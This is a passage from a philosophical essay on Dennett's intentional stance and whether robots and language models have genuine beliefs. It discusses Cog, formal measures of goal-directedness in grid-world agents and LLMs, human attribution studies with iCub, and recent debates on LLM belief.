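3. Therefore, either both the robot's meaning and ours are merely derived, or the robot's can be as genuine as ours.

Step 1 is true of the robot's original goal, because you are the reason it wants electricity. But you didn't give it its thoughts about the dam. It has those because it saw the dam, bargained over it and went to work on it. Nobody decided that one of the robot's states should be about this dam, in the way that a vending machine's owner decides what Q is about. Step 2 has the same gap, so this weakness in step 1 doesn't undermine the comparison. Natural selection may explain why people want food, but people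 can also think about vending machines, which played no part in their evolution.

Step 2 also has a weakness, which Dennett saw. The robot's builder had a purpose in mind, but natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing. Dennett remarked that genes "could not be more stupid". If natural selection doesn't literally have purposes, our thoughts don't get their meaning from anything that already had meaning, so they would have original intentionality by the usual definition.

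Dennett replied that natural selection responds to reasons without representing them. It favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a thumping noise. Anyone who says eyes are for seeing relies on reasons of this kind. He therefore held that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection does, and that ours derives from it.

This stretches the word too far, since these reasons, like a heart's function, are not about anything. Dennett would have done better to say that meaning can arise from a process that has none. Our thoughts would then count as original, but he would still have a good answer to people who think a mechanism can mean something only if something that already has thoughts gives it meaning.

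Someone could try to avoid step 3 by saying that a mindless process can produce original meaning, while a maker with a purpose can produce only the derived kind. Suppose an exact copy of your robot had evolved, without a designer, from machines left running in an abandoned factory. On this view, both robots mend the dam but only the copy is really thinking about it, which is hard to believe. Dennett (1994), in *The Practical Requirements for Making a Conscious Robot*, called this sort of view "origin chauvinism" and compared it to thinking that a perfect imitation of a wine must taste worse than the real thing.

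This is a little awkward for Dennett, because he had used history to determine what Q meant in Panama. But he took some of that back later in the 1988 paper. He wrote that the franchise holder may be a fool, and that his choice of the device also needs interpreting. Someone who sets out to make a watch may produce an object that is useless as a watch but superb as a paperweight. Dennett concluded that what a thing does well is usually a better guide to its function than what its maker intended. By that standard, the evolved robot and the engineered one have the same functions. The argument gives us better grounds for treating the robot's meaning as genuine than for calling our own derived.

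### Searle, Fodor and Dretske

Searle could agree that natural selection produced the brain but still deny that this makes our thoughts derivative. A wing has its shape because of natural selection, but the shape still belongs to the wing. He could say that thoughts likewise have their meaning because of what brains can do, whatever made the brains.

This is a good answer to the claim that our meaning is *derived*, but Dennett would question whether meaning is like shape. We can measure a wing without knowing where the bird lives, but we could not find out what Q means by taking the coin tester apart. He thought a shopping list in somebody's head was no different in this respect from one on paper, because what the items mean depends on their role in a larger scheme of purposes.

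Many people will feel that they simply know what their own thoughts mean. In a book on Wittgenstein, the American philosopher Saul Kripke called it bizarre to suppose that he lacked direct access to what he meant by "plus". Dennett thought this conviction lay behind the whole doctrine of original intentionality. It cannot settle the case of Jones, who would feel equally sure on either planet. But accepting Dennett's view would mean giving it up, because the meaning of a person's thought could then change, as Q's did, without any change inside the person and without the person noticing.

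Dretske thought aboutness itself was common. According to *Robot Intentionality IV*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he held that even a compass is about magnetic north in a weak sense, because north causes the needle to point as it does. He wanted to explain error, and for that he needed states with a function nobody had assigned to them. He thought an animal's states could acquire such functions through learning.

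Dennett asked Dretske about the survival robot. Dretske replied that it would have no original intentionality on the day it was finished, but could acquire some by learning from its surroundings. So one of Dennett's main opponents accepted that an artefact could come to have thoughts of its own, though the two disagreed about how this could happen.

Fodor objected that Dretske's account needs a moment when learning ends and mistakes become possible, as if somebody blew a whistle to end practice and start the match. Dennett agreed, and added that natural selection also works by trial and error. He argued that if learning can give meaning to an animal's states, selection should be able to give meaning to inherited ones.

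Dretske answered that there are no innate beliefs. Dennett's counterexample was the cuckoo, which hatches in another bird's nest and promptly tries to roll the other eggs out. The chick does this without being taught, and the behavior has a plain purpose. But as Dennett himself said, the chick may not understand that purpose, so Dretske could reasonably deny that it has any belief about rivals. The whistle isn't a decisive objection either. Dennett had insisted that there is no exact moment when an improved thermostat begins to represent the world, so he could hardly demand one from Dretske.

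A more serious difficulty is saying exactly what a state means once it has a function. Many animals have nerve circuits that respond to patterns with left-right symmetry. A cautious description is that such a circuit signals a symmetrical pattern on the retina. But the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg argued that what looks like this in nature is another animal facing you. Dennett therefore suggested that the signal means, roughly, "someone is looking at you". This explains why a fish prepares to flee when the circuit responds, and why a response to an ecologically unimportant pattern is a false alarm. The cautious description makes the signal correct every time, but leaves out what it is for. Still, "predator" and "predator, rival or mate" seem to fit the fish's signal equally well, and Dennett thought there was no fact about which was right.

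Fodor wanted to explain error without relying on learning or evolution. Suppose Jones sees a cow in bad light and says "horse". He wouldn't have said it if the word had no connection with horses, but that connection doesn't depend on his ever mistaking a cow for one. Fodor thought this one-way dependence made it an error to call the cow a horse. Dennett asked how Fodor knew that the word meant *horse* rather than *horse or similar-looking quadruped*. If it meant the latter, Jones made no mistake. Dennett thought Fodor could rule this out only by looking inward or by asking what Jones's response was for, and Fodor was trying to avoid explanations that appeal to purpose.

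Fodor's test works fairly well for cows, because Jones would take back the word "horse" in better light. It is harder to apply to schmorses, since anything that stopped Jones responding to horses would stop him responding to schmorses too. The same problem arises with quarters and balboas.

In another of Dennett's examples, a tribe uses the word "glug" for the explosive gas in its marshes, which is always methane. A visitor shows them some acetylene, and they call it glug. They know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done settles whether "glug" meant methane or any gas of that general kind. There seems to be no hidden fact to discover, and it is hard to see what Fodor or Searle would gain by insisting on one. But uncertainty about exactly what a word covers does not put the rest of its meaning in doubt. The tribe certainly believes that glug is dangerous near a fire, and a robot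 that had seen it explode might believe so too.

### Who interprets the interpreter?

If Q gets its meaning from the people who use the machine, we can ask where those people's thoughts get their meaning. Brandom bases an objection to Dennett on this question in *Making It Explicit*. Someone who treats a chess computer as believing that it can win a knight must already have thoughts about knights and about believing. If the computer has beliefs because she takes the intentional stance toward it, something else must explain why she has beliefs. Appealing to a second interpreter would raise the same question about that person, and she can't produce her first thoughts by interpreting herself, because interpreting requires thoughts.

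Brandom concluded that the stance could explain content only of a second-hand kind, and that the original kind belongs to communities.

The objection is strong against Dennett's 1971 definition, which made being an intentional system depend on somebody's strategy. It also applies to a view he sketched at the end of *The Intentional Stance* (1987), which Fodor and Lepore discuss. On that view there are, strictly speaking, no beliefs or desires, though talk of them is "practically indispensable". But such talk can be indispensable only to somebody who wants to get something done, and who therefore has at least one desire.

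The best answer open to Dennett is that interpreters discover beliefs rather than create them. A wine glass in an empty house is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a real pattern in somebody's behaviour exists whether or not anyone notices it. On this view, the interpreter, like the chess computer, has beliefs because her behaviour has the right pattern. She doesn't need a second interpreter in order to have them, so the regress never starts.

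Brandom could reply that Dennett's explanation is still circular. Dennett explains belief in terms of what a good interpreter would attribute, but attributing a belief is itself a kind of believing. Explaining fragility in terms of breaking avoids this problem because breaking is something other than fragility.

Dennett could try to break the circle by starting with creatures that anticipate one another without having any concept of belief. A fox runs to where the rabbit is heading, taking advantage of the rabbit's goal without thinking about goals. Full interpretation could have developed from abilities like this. Brandom would have trouble objecting, since the first speakers in his story must likewise have treated one another as committed to things before any of them could think about commitments.

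This seems to remove the regress but not entirely the circle. Dennett can tell us which systems have beliefs, but he probably can't explain what belief is to someone who doesn't already have the idea. This limitation applies to his account of humans as much as of machines, so it gives us no special reason to doubt the survival robot. Brandom's own theory would require more of the robot. But unlike Sellars's robot, which was alone in its field, this one makes agreements with other robots. If they can complain when it fails to turn up at the dam, and it can offer an excuse, it may meet Brandom's requirements too.

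### Cog

Dennett soon had a chance to work on a real robot when he joined the team building Cog at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its leader, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, had made his name with machines that behaved like insects. Bryson (2006), a graduate student on the team, recalls in *The attentional spotlight* that Brooks had planned to build an iguana next, then a cat, and then perhaps a human being. After a sabbatical in 1992, he decided that he could take on only one more big fight and went straight to the human being, choosing a two-year-old. Discover's *The Robot That Loves People* adds that Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, inspired him. Work on Cog began in 1993.

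Cog was about the size of an adult but had no legs and was bolted to a stand at the hips. Each eye combined a sharp, narrow view with a blurred, wide one, and its computing power was roughly that of 64 Macintosh II computers. The team planned to give Cog a long infancy and have it learn from anyone willing to spend time with it. Dennett wrote that Cog would want to keep its mother's face in view, and that the team was considering several graduate students for the role of mother.

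Dennett hoped Cog would help with some philosophical questions about meaning. Critics had complained that when an AI program contains a symbol for milk or Chicago, nothing connects the symbol with the real thing. Dennett didn't think much of this complaint, but he thought it could not arise for Cog. Any symbols Cog acquired would be connected with its surroundings in the same way as a child's. If Cog ever said something about Chicago, we could ask whether it knew enough to be talking about the city, as we might ask about a young child.

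Haugeland had argued that nothing could *matter* to a traditional AI program. But Cog would have to protect itself. Its elbow motors stuck out where they could easily hit things, and the team planned to cover these "funny bones" with a sensitive skin that would set off an alarm. A gentle touch and a painful knock might send the same signal. Dennett said the difference would lie in how Cog's control system responded to the signal, and that Cog's experience could change that response.

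The most important difference between Cog and the coin tester is that Cog's own mistakes could damage it. The franchise holder decides what Q is for, and it makes no difference to the coin tester whether he is right. If Cog treated a damaging knock as a friendly touch, it would break its own elbow. Cog would not have chosen its aversion to damage, which would come from its engineers, but we did not choose ours either.

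Dennett went on to describe Cog as capable of crude pleasure and pain, and challenged sceptics to explain why these would be any less real than a clam's or a housefly's. This goes beyond the claim about meaning, since someone could accept that the signal means danger to Cog and still doubt that Cog feels pain.

Dennett also expected the engineers to lose their authority over what Cog's states meant. Suppose they set it up to say "it's green" whenever it is in a certain internal state, but after months of learning it says this in states that only roughly resemble the original. Have the words changed their meaning? Dennett answered "Maybe", but thought it more important that Cog might become the main source of information about its own states. He predicted that if Cog ever learned to hold a proper conversation, it would know as much about what it was doing and feeling as the people watching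 its monitors.

Cog never got that far. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment* (Dennett 1995), Dennett reported that its eyes were still "unseeing", though they turned towards anyone who entered the room and followed them. He found that this unsettled even people who knew how Cog worked. Brooks noticed the same thing and remarked in *A Talk by Rodney Brooks* that a system with very little inside it seemed "eerily human". People were adopting the intentional stance towards Cog well before it could do much to justify it. By 1998, when Cog was four, it had learned to reach for something it saw, MIT News reported.

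The plans for pain made little progress either. Dennett brought Nikola Grahek, a pain specialist, to the team's meetings, and Brooks asked the students whether Cog would need something like pain to protect itself. According to Bryson, none of them was eager to take on the work. An unsuccessful early funding application had scheduled Dennett's theory of consciousness to emerge in Cog by 1996. Ten years after that date, Bryson wrote that the project had never come close to testing his ideas as the team had hoped.

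Development of Cog had stopped by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum. In a later interview posted on Dailymotion, Dennett said he did not expect anyone to build a really conscious humanoid in the foreseeable future, and that there were "some pretty good reasons not to try".

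## Measuring the stance in simulated agents and a humanoid robot

A psychologist could measure how readily people adopt the intentional stance towards a robot such as Cog, while an engineer could measure how well the stance predicts what the robot does. Dennett's criterion for being a believer depends on the engineer's measurement.

Recent writers on AI seem to disagree partly because they have different measurements in mind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people's willingness to describe a machine as having beliefs can come from their own dispositions, so it is not evidence that the machine has any. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that anyone who takes Dennett's criterion seriously should count the usefulness of such descriptions as good evidence that the machine really is an agent. Both can be right, because people's willingness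 to use a description may not match how well it predicts.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They left out the design stance and compared two kinds of hypothesis about a moving object. A "device" responds to its immediate surroundings by a fixed rule, while an "agent" chooses moves that bring it closer to a goal. Before seeing any moves, we give each kind a probability of one half. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

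P(agent | moves) = *G* / (*G* + *D*).

*G* is the average probability of the object's actual moves under the agent hypotheses, and *D* is the average under the device hypotheses. So the object is probably an agent if its moves were much more likely on the assumption that it had a goal than on the assumption that it was a device.

The object was a triangle in a grid world, a simulated floor of square cells with walls and four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. An agent usually takes a best move towards its balloon but sometimes makes a mistake, and the calculation averages over all possible error rates. A device responds only to what is in the cell ahead and the direction of its last move. This gives 24 possible situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4<sup>24</sup> (about 280 trillion) possible rules. Devices can also sometimes depart from their rules.

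The experimenters could steer the triangle along any path. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of *D* and *G* for some of these paths, so a lower figure means a better prediction.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device, almost certainly |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent, 99.9% |
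| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent, over 99.9% |
| Headed for one balloon, then turned back for the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent, almost certainly |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, 92% |

For the straight run to the magenta balloon, *G* is e<sup>−11.31</sup>, or about 12 in a million, and *D* is e<sup>−18.16</sup>, or about 13 in a billion, so the agent hypotheses are about 940 times more probable. Dividing the size of each exponent by ln 2 gives a description length of about 16 bits for the agent and 26 for the device. Describing the run by its goal therefore saves about ten bits, much as the rule for printing bars saved bits in Dennett's account of real patterns.

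The device hypotheses' win on the random path is less informative than it looks, because they did only slightly less badly than the other side. Someone who gave each of the four moves a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either side's score.

The results also depend on which goals the measurer allows. The triangle that seemed to change its mind counted as an agent because, for that path, Orseau and colleagues used a version of the calculation in which agents can switch goals. Without switching, the agent figure rises to 92.14 and the triangle counts as a device. On another path, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the calculation classed it as a device. A simple rule predicted its moves well, but the calculation did not test whether a goal of avoiding walls would also predict them, because the only goals on the list were the balloons.

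Orseau and colleagues also considered devices that can run any program, with shorter programs counting as more probable. Such a device could contain a planner and imitate an agent with limited extra code, so the distinction between devices and agents becomes much weaker. If we also penalise programs for long running times but don't penalise agent hypotheses for the time spent planning, almost everything may start to look like an agent. Nozick's Martians, who could calculate with no trouble, would presumably gain little from the agent hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues accept that their probability is subjective and depends on what the observer knows and can compute. Dennett had hoped to avoid this dependence on the observer when he said that how well the stance works is an objective fact.

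### Better than a guess

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, compared the goal-seeking description with plain guessing instead of a mechanical rule. To use their measure, we first choose a goal and give each outcome a number, its utility, for how well it serves that goal. Then we imagine a noisy goal-seeker, which tends to choose options with higher expected utility but doesn't always do so. A parameter β determines how reliable it is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more often. The score for a single decision with *n* options is

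score = max<sub>β</sub> average of [ln *p*<sub>β</sub>(choice) − ln(1/*n*)],

where *p*<sub>β</sub>(choice) is the probability that the noisy goal-seeker gives to the choice the system actually made. In words, we find the noisy goal-seeker that predicts the system best and work out how much better it does than someone who gives every option the same probability. If there are several decisions, we add up the results. The unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

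In their example, a mouse has cheese to its left or right equally often. Suppose it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best predictor is a goal-seeker that also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.500. A uniform guess averages ln ½, or about −0.693. The difference is 0.193 nats per choice.

| How often the mouse goes towards the cheese | Best goal-seeker's average | Score in nats |
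|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90% | −0.325 | 0.368 |
| 80% | −0.500 | 0.193 |
| 50% | −0.693 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0.693 |

The score measures the evidence that the mouse is seeking a goal. Eight right choices out of ten are 6.9 times as probable if the mouse tends to go the right way 80% of the time than if it chooses by coin toss. Ten out of ten are 1,024 times as probable if the mouse always goes the right way than if it chooses by coin toss.

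Dennett's lectern scores zero, as it should, because it has only one option and a uniform guess already predicts it perfectly. A thermostat that always turns the heat on in a cold room and off in a warm one scores the full 0.693 nats per choice, the same as a perfect mouse. Orseau and colleagues, by contrast, treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because the mechanical rule is about as simple as the goal. The 2024 measure doesn't test whether a mechanical description would predict just as well, which was the objection to crediting a mousetrap with beliefs. A high score therefore shows that the intentional stance works, but not that we need it.

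MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. A simulated agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off the cliff between them. Three times in ten, wind carries it one square further up than its move would have. With a single goal square, an agent that always made the best move scored 37.8 nats. Agents that moved at random one time in ten scored 2.4, and those that did so half the time scored 0.20. The first drop is surprisingly steep, probably because the noisy goal-seeker makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while these agents made mistakes just as often beside the cliff as anywhere else.

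In a second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues made the task easier by adding goal squares. The perfect agent's score fell to 21.4 with two squares and 16.8 with three, because reaching a goal is weaker evidence of pursuing it when the goal is easier to reach. With four squares the score rose to 18.9, which this explanation doesn't predict.

MacDermott and colleagues also had a program search for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour. The score for that goal stayed between 32 and 36 nats however many squares counted as the true goal. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if only those were its goal. With one goal square, the search reached 34.3 nats but the true goal scored 37.8, so the search had evidently missed the best fit. The paper warns that the search gives only a lower bound.

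### Choosing the goals

Suppose another mouse always goes left, wherever the cheese is. If we measure it against the goal of getting cheese, it succeeds half the time and scores 0. If we measure the same behaviour against the goal of being on the left, it scores 0.693.

Any system that behaves predictably gets a perfect score if its goal is defined as doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model against the text it produces would not be very informative. They propose defining goals by effects on the system's surroundings and leaving out its own actions. But the score will be too low if the measurer omits the right effect, so a low score may only mean that nobody thought of the right goal.

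Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any piece, whether cream cheese would do, and whether it wants cheese or only wants to stop being hungry. They point out that the method assumes a single agent in surroundings that don't react to it. If two mice are after the same cheese, a mouse that walks away from it may be bluffing. Working out what each mouse thinks the other will do soon becomes too much to compute. In their view, a score measures how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system itself.

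Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score belongs to a pairing of a system with a goal. But once we fix the goal, the situations and the options, every correct calculation gives the same score, and the mouse's behavior can raise or lower it. Similarly, how well a map fits a town depends on what we choose to show, but some maps are still plainly wrong. The questions about kinds of cheese resemble Dennett's case of horses and schmorses, where he thought there was sometimes no fact about which interpretation was right. An interpretivist can therefore accept most of what Rajcic and Søgaard say and still keep the measurement.

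Both measures give the same score to any two systems that behave identically in the same situations, because the formulas include only the situations, choices and goals under consideration, and nothing about what happens inside the system. The 2018 calculation gives a triangle that plans its own route the same probability of being an agent as a triangle that an experimenter steers along that route. Block's table machine would likewise score the same as the person it copied. Someone who accepts Dennett's original criterion would consider this result correct. But if some inner states must also play the same role in many different situations, as the table machine example suggests, then no score of this kind can be the whole test.

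### Abilities and beliefs

The last row of the table for the mouse shows another limitation. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as highly as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues say that it scores highly because its behaviour is unlikely to be an accident, and that a minus sign would distinguish the two mice. But the sign could not show whether the runaway mouse dislikes cheese or wants it and is wrong about where it is. This is the old difficulty about the man under the tree, whose behaviour shows what he believes only if we already know what he wants. In the grid-world calculations, the goal-seeker always knows the layout, so we only have to infer what it wants.

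A system may also want something and be bad at getting it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate motivation from ability with the formula

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result).

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give an average height of 15 cm. The model's accuracy when measuring blocks as a separate task predicts a tower of 18 cm, but it builds one of 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. Everitt and colleagues tested eight language models in this way in the spring of 2025 and found that most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. Those models are now well out of date, but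 the formula also applies to later ones.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) again used the grid world and also examined the agent's internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a text map and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. It chose a best move 97% of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 79% on 15 by 15 grids. When the grid contained a key that opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

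They then trained a small network to reconstruct the map from the model's internal activity. On grids of 11 by 11 squares, it got about three quarters of the squares right, and even on the largest grids it placed the goal within two squares of its true position on average. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real map, 58% on average would have been correct on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures came from an inaccurate map rather than the lack of a goal. If so, the model resembles Isabella, who drove south to look for Chicago because her map showed it there.

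This is promising, but a wrong move will sometimes fit a wrong map by luck, since several moves are often equally good on an open grid. Across all moves, the model's choices agreed with the real map slightly more often than with the reconstructed one (about 87% versus 82.5%). It is also unclear whether the model uses the information the network found to choose its moves. When Arghal and colleagues altered the internal activity at a single layer, the model's moves did not change, and they had to intervene at every layer at once to have any effect.

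Other work still requires the observer to make choices. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) builds on earlier mathematics that interprets a system's inner states as beliefs about its surroundings and requires those beliefs to change consistently as evidence comes in. Even with this restriction, the same system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. The measures described so far also assume that somebody has already picked out the agent. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) sets a program the harder task of watching a scene and working out which things in it are agents and what they are trying to do. In September 2026, *Math for AI safety* was still inviting mathematicians to define "goal" and "belief" precisely.

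### Picture stories about iCub

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) asked people what they thought of a machine, which none of these calculations involves. They made 34 stories, each told in three photographs of iCub, a humanoid robot with a childlike face, doing something such as reaching for an object or looking at a person. Under each story was a slider between two sentences, one explaining the robot's behaviour by a mental state such as curiosity or a desire, and the other by a mechanical cause such as calibration. The 106 Italian-speaking volunteers moved the slider towards the explanation they found more plausible.

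The average answer was 40.73 on a scale from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mentalistic). Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that this is significantly above 0, but that requires only that people sometimes moved the slider off the mechanical end. The variation in the answers is more interesting. One story averaged 10.07 and another 78.16. People also disagreed about the same story. The standard deviation for many stories was around 40 points, close to the maximum of about 50, so many answers must have been near one end or the other. Of the 89 volunteers who knew nothing about robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones.

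The study had no human comparison. Marchesi and colleagues tried to design one, but people found it very strange to read that a person was calibrating his motors. The volunteers could also only choose between two ready-made sentences, so someone who preferred the mentalistic one may simply have thought it described the photographs better.

The results are about the observers, because they don't depend on whether iCub had any goals. The stories were fictional, and Marchesi and colleagues had digitally edited the pictures in ten of them. Every story showed the same robot with the same facial expression, yet the average answer differed by 68 points between one story and another. The volunteers made no predictions that could turn out right or wrong. Marchesi and colleagues say that people can adopt the intentional stance towards a robot without the robot having true intentionality.

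### What makes people adopt the stance

Later experiments changed what people saw or were told. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* reports a study in Singapore that repeated an earlier Italian one. People gave more mentalistic answers after spending time with an iCub that behaved in a human-like way, but not after meeting one that behaved like a machine. So a robot's behaviour influences the answers, but an engineer can produce human-like behaviour without giving the robot any thoughts.

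An opponent's appearance may matter less than one would expect. In *Beyond human-likeness*, Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024) had 42 people play games against a human, a humanoid robot, a more mechanical-looking robot and a computer program while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Participants attributed more mind to more human-like opponents, but how sociable an opponent seemed mattered at least as much.

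What people hear about a robot can change how they see its face. In an experiment in *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces*, some participants read that a robot reported children to the secret police, and others read that it taught social skills to people with autism. The robots' expressions were neutral, but participants saw them as more negative after the bad description and more positive after the good one.

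Some of the variation exists before anyone sees a robot. *Intentional or Designed?* reports that Bossi and colleagues (2020) could predict from people's resting brain activity whether those people would tend to explain a robot's behaviour by intentions or by its design. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021) revised the iCub questionnaire in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* to measure such differences between people.

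The questionnaires have limits even as evidence about observers. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* notes that surveys based on pictures or text capture people's considered opinions, not their immediate reactions. Somebody might tick "calibration" on a form and still apologise to a robot after bumping into it. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, adds that people can ascribe a belief to a robot without thinking that the belief really exists, and that few studies have asked about this directly. Two people could both say that iCub wants the ball, and predict the same next move, while only one of them believes it really wants anything.

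Orseau and colleagues suggested comparing their calculation with human judgements. An experimenter could stop the triangle halfway along each path and ask people to describe what it is doing and predict its next five moves. If those who said "it wants the blue balloon" predicted better than those who said "it turns when it meets a wall", adopting the stance would have been justified for that path. On the path where the triangle only followed walls, adopting the stance should make people's predictions worse.

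## Large language models

A large language model estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Engineers first divide the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turn each token into a long list of numbers called a vector. In pre-training, the model predicts the next token in passages that people have written. After each prediction, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model, called weights, to make the right token more probable. In fine-tuning, people or other programs grade the model's answers, and further adjustments make highly graded answers more likely. To reply to somebody, the model picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

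The chatbots of 2022 did this with text alone. The agents of 2026 also take in images, search the web, write and run programs, and respond to the results, and they can work on one task for hours. The objection that a model has encountered only text may therefore have been correct about the chatbots but not about the agents. Objections to anything that works by predicting tokens apply to both.

### What the agent will do next

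Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent that her website has been rejecting card payments since Tuesday and asks it to find out why. To predict the agent's first step from the physical stance, we would have to trace the model's arithmetic. A model with 70 billion weights does roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token, so writing a 300-token plan takes about 42 trillion. At one operation per second, a person would need more than a million years to do them all.

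The design stance doesn't help much either. We know that engineers trained the model to predict text and then to be useful, but that would be true whatever it did next. From the intentional stance, the agent wants to find the fault and believes it appeared on Tuesday, so it will probably look for something that changed that day. If it discovers that a security certificate expired on Tuesday, we can also predict that it will lose interest in the other changes.

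The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have proposed a general scheme for such predictions. According to Beckmann and Butlin's *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the scheme attributes to a model the desire to be helpful, honest and harmless, along with any goals the prompt gives it. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* points out that researchers already describe their experiments on models in terms of mental states, and argues that Dennett's theory can justify doing so.

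*AI and World Models* (2026) blames the habit on an instinct to attribute a mind to anything that converses with us, and states flatly that a language model contains no beliefs. The instinct did mislead people who confided in Weizenbaum's simple program. But Dennett's criterion is whether the shopkeeper's predictions come true, not what prompted her to make them.

### Shanahan on the word "belief"

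The British AI researcher Murray Shanahan urged caution early, in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). He pointed out that when we ask a model who first walked on the Moon, we are really asking which words are likely to follow ours in human writing. He also distinguished the model from a chatbot built around it. The model only turns a string of tokens into probabilities for the next token, and does nothing until somebody connects it to a program that picks tokens and takes turns with a user.

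Many readers took Shanahan to mean that such systems are *just* predictors and cannot have beliefs. He denied this in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), saying that he was interested, like Wittgenstein, in how we use words and disliked pronouncements about what things really are. He was happy to say that ChatGPT "thinks" somebody wrote a certain paper, because this helps us follow the conversation. But he thought the word "belief" applies most naturally to creatures that find things out and change what they do in response. We can go and look whether a pot is full of water, but a text-only chatbot can't.

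Shanahan ranked systems by how comfortably the word fits them. The bare model comes lowest, followed by the simple chatbot, systems that can see, systems that can fetch web pages or run code, and systems that control a robot or a figure in a virtual world. The shopkeeper's agent ranks high on this scale. It can't walk over to a pot, but it can open the certificate, find that its first guess was wrong and try something else. So by Shanahan's own standard, his 2022 warning applies less to current agents than to the chatbots he was writing about.

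### Two ways to explain belief away

Many objections to machine belief start from the mistakes models make. A pupil who does well on his own tutor's arithmetic tests, but no better than chance on anyone else's, has probably memorised the answers. A model that solves a problem but fails when somebody rewords it looks much like this pupil.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) reply in *Deflating Deflationism* that a failure may have another explanation. Older models often miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they received the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry" and had no direct access to the letters, a problem more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. People make strange mistakes too. Many answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Similarly, older models gave the stock answer to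 a riddle about a surgeon, that the surgeon was the boy's mother, even in a version that made the surgeon a man.

These replies show that a few odd failures don't refute the claim that a model has beliefs, but the replies are not evidence for the claim. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that a bad enough pattern of errors would count against it.

Other objections are based on how a model works or how engineers made it. If it is only multiplying matrices, or only predicting tokens, we don't seem to need beliefs to explain what it writes. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this argument works only if the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one and is better. We don't usually think that explaining what a person does by nerve cells competes with explaining it by beliefs. And "predicting the next token" covers very different tasks. To complete "All men are mortal, Socrates is a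 man, therefore Socrates is", a model may have to do some logic. Since "it predicts the next token" fits any output, we can't use it to work out which output to expect.

They make an exception for consciousness. The training text is full of people describing their experiences, which plausibly explains why a model can produce similar descriptions without having any experiences. The exception seems to extend further than they say, because the text is also full of people stating their beliefs. A model's statement that it believes something is therefore poor evidence that it does. How it uses the information is better evidence, for example when the agent stops looking at other changes after finding the expired certificate.

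Grzankowski and colleagues end with a view they call modest inflationism. They take a thin account of belief from Fodor, on which a belief is an inner state that has content and plays roughly the causal role we expect of beliefs. A model with such states would have "F-beliefs", even if human beliefs involve more. They also treat people's readiness to attribute beliefs to models as some evidence about what the word "belief" covers. This evidence looks weak, since a robot's reputation can change what people see in its face. But the thin account doesn't depend on it, and applying that account means looking for the right states inside the model.

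Goldstein and Levinstein looked for these states and examined how models act. They concluded that models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for inner representations. They were less sure that a model's outputs were stable enough for it to count as pursuing goals. Its behaviour in games was suggestive, but they called the evidence "not decisive". They wrote before agents could work for hours on one task, and such agents seem to supply some of the missing evidence.

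Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever went further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from everyday observations, such as "the model answered a question." Answering usually takes knowledge, knowledge requires belief, and acting on a belief requires desires and intentions, so they conclude that models have all of these. They leave consciousness out. The argument depends on the initial observation. Searle would say that a model no more answers a question than a telephone does, and the later steps give him no reason to accept that it does.

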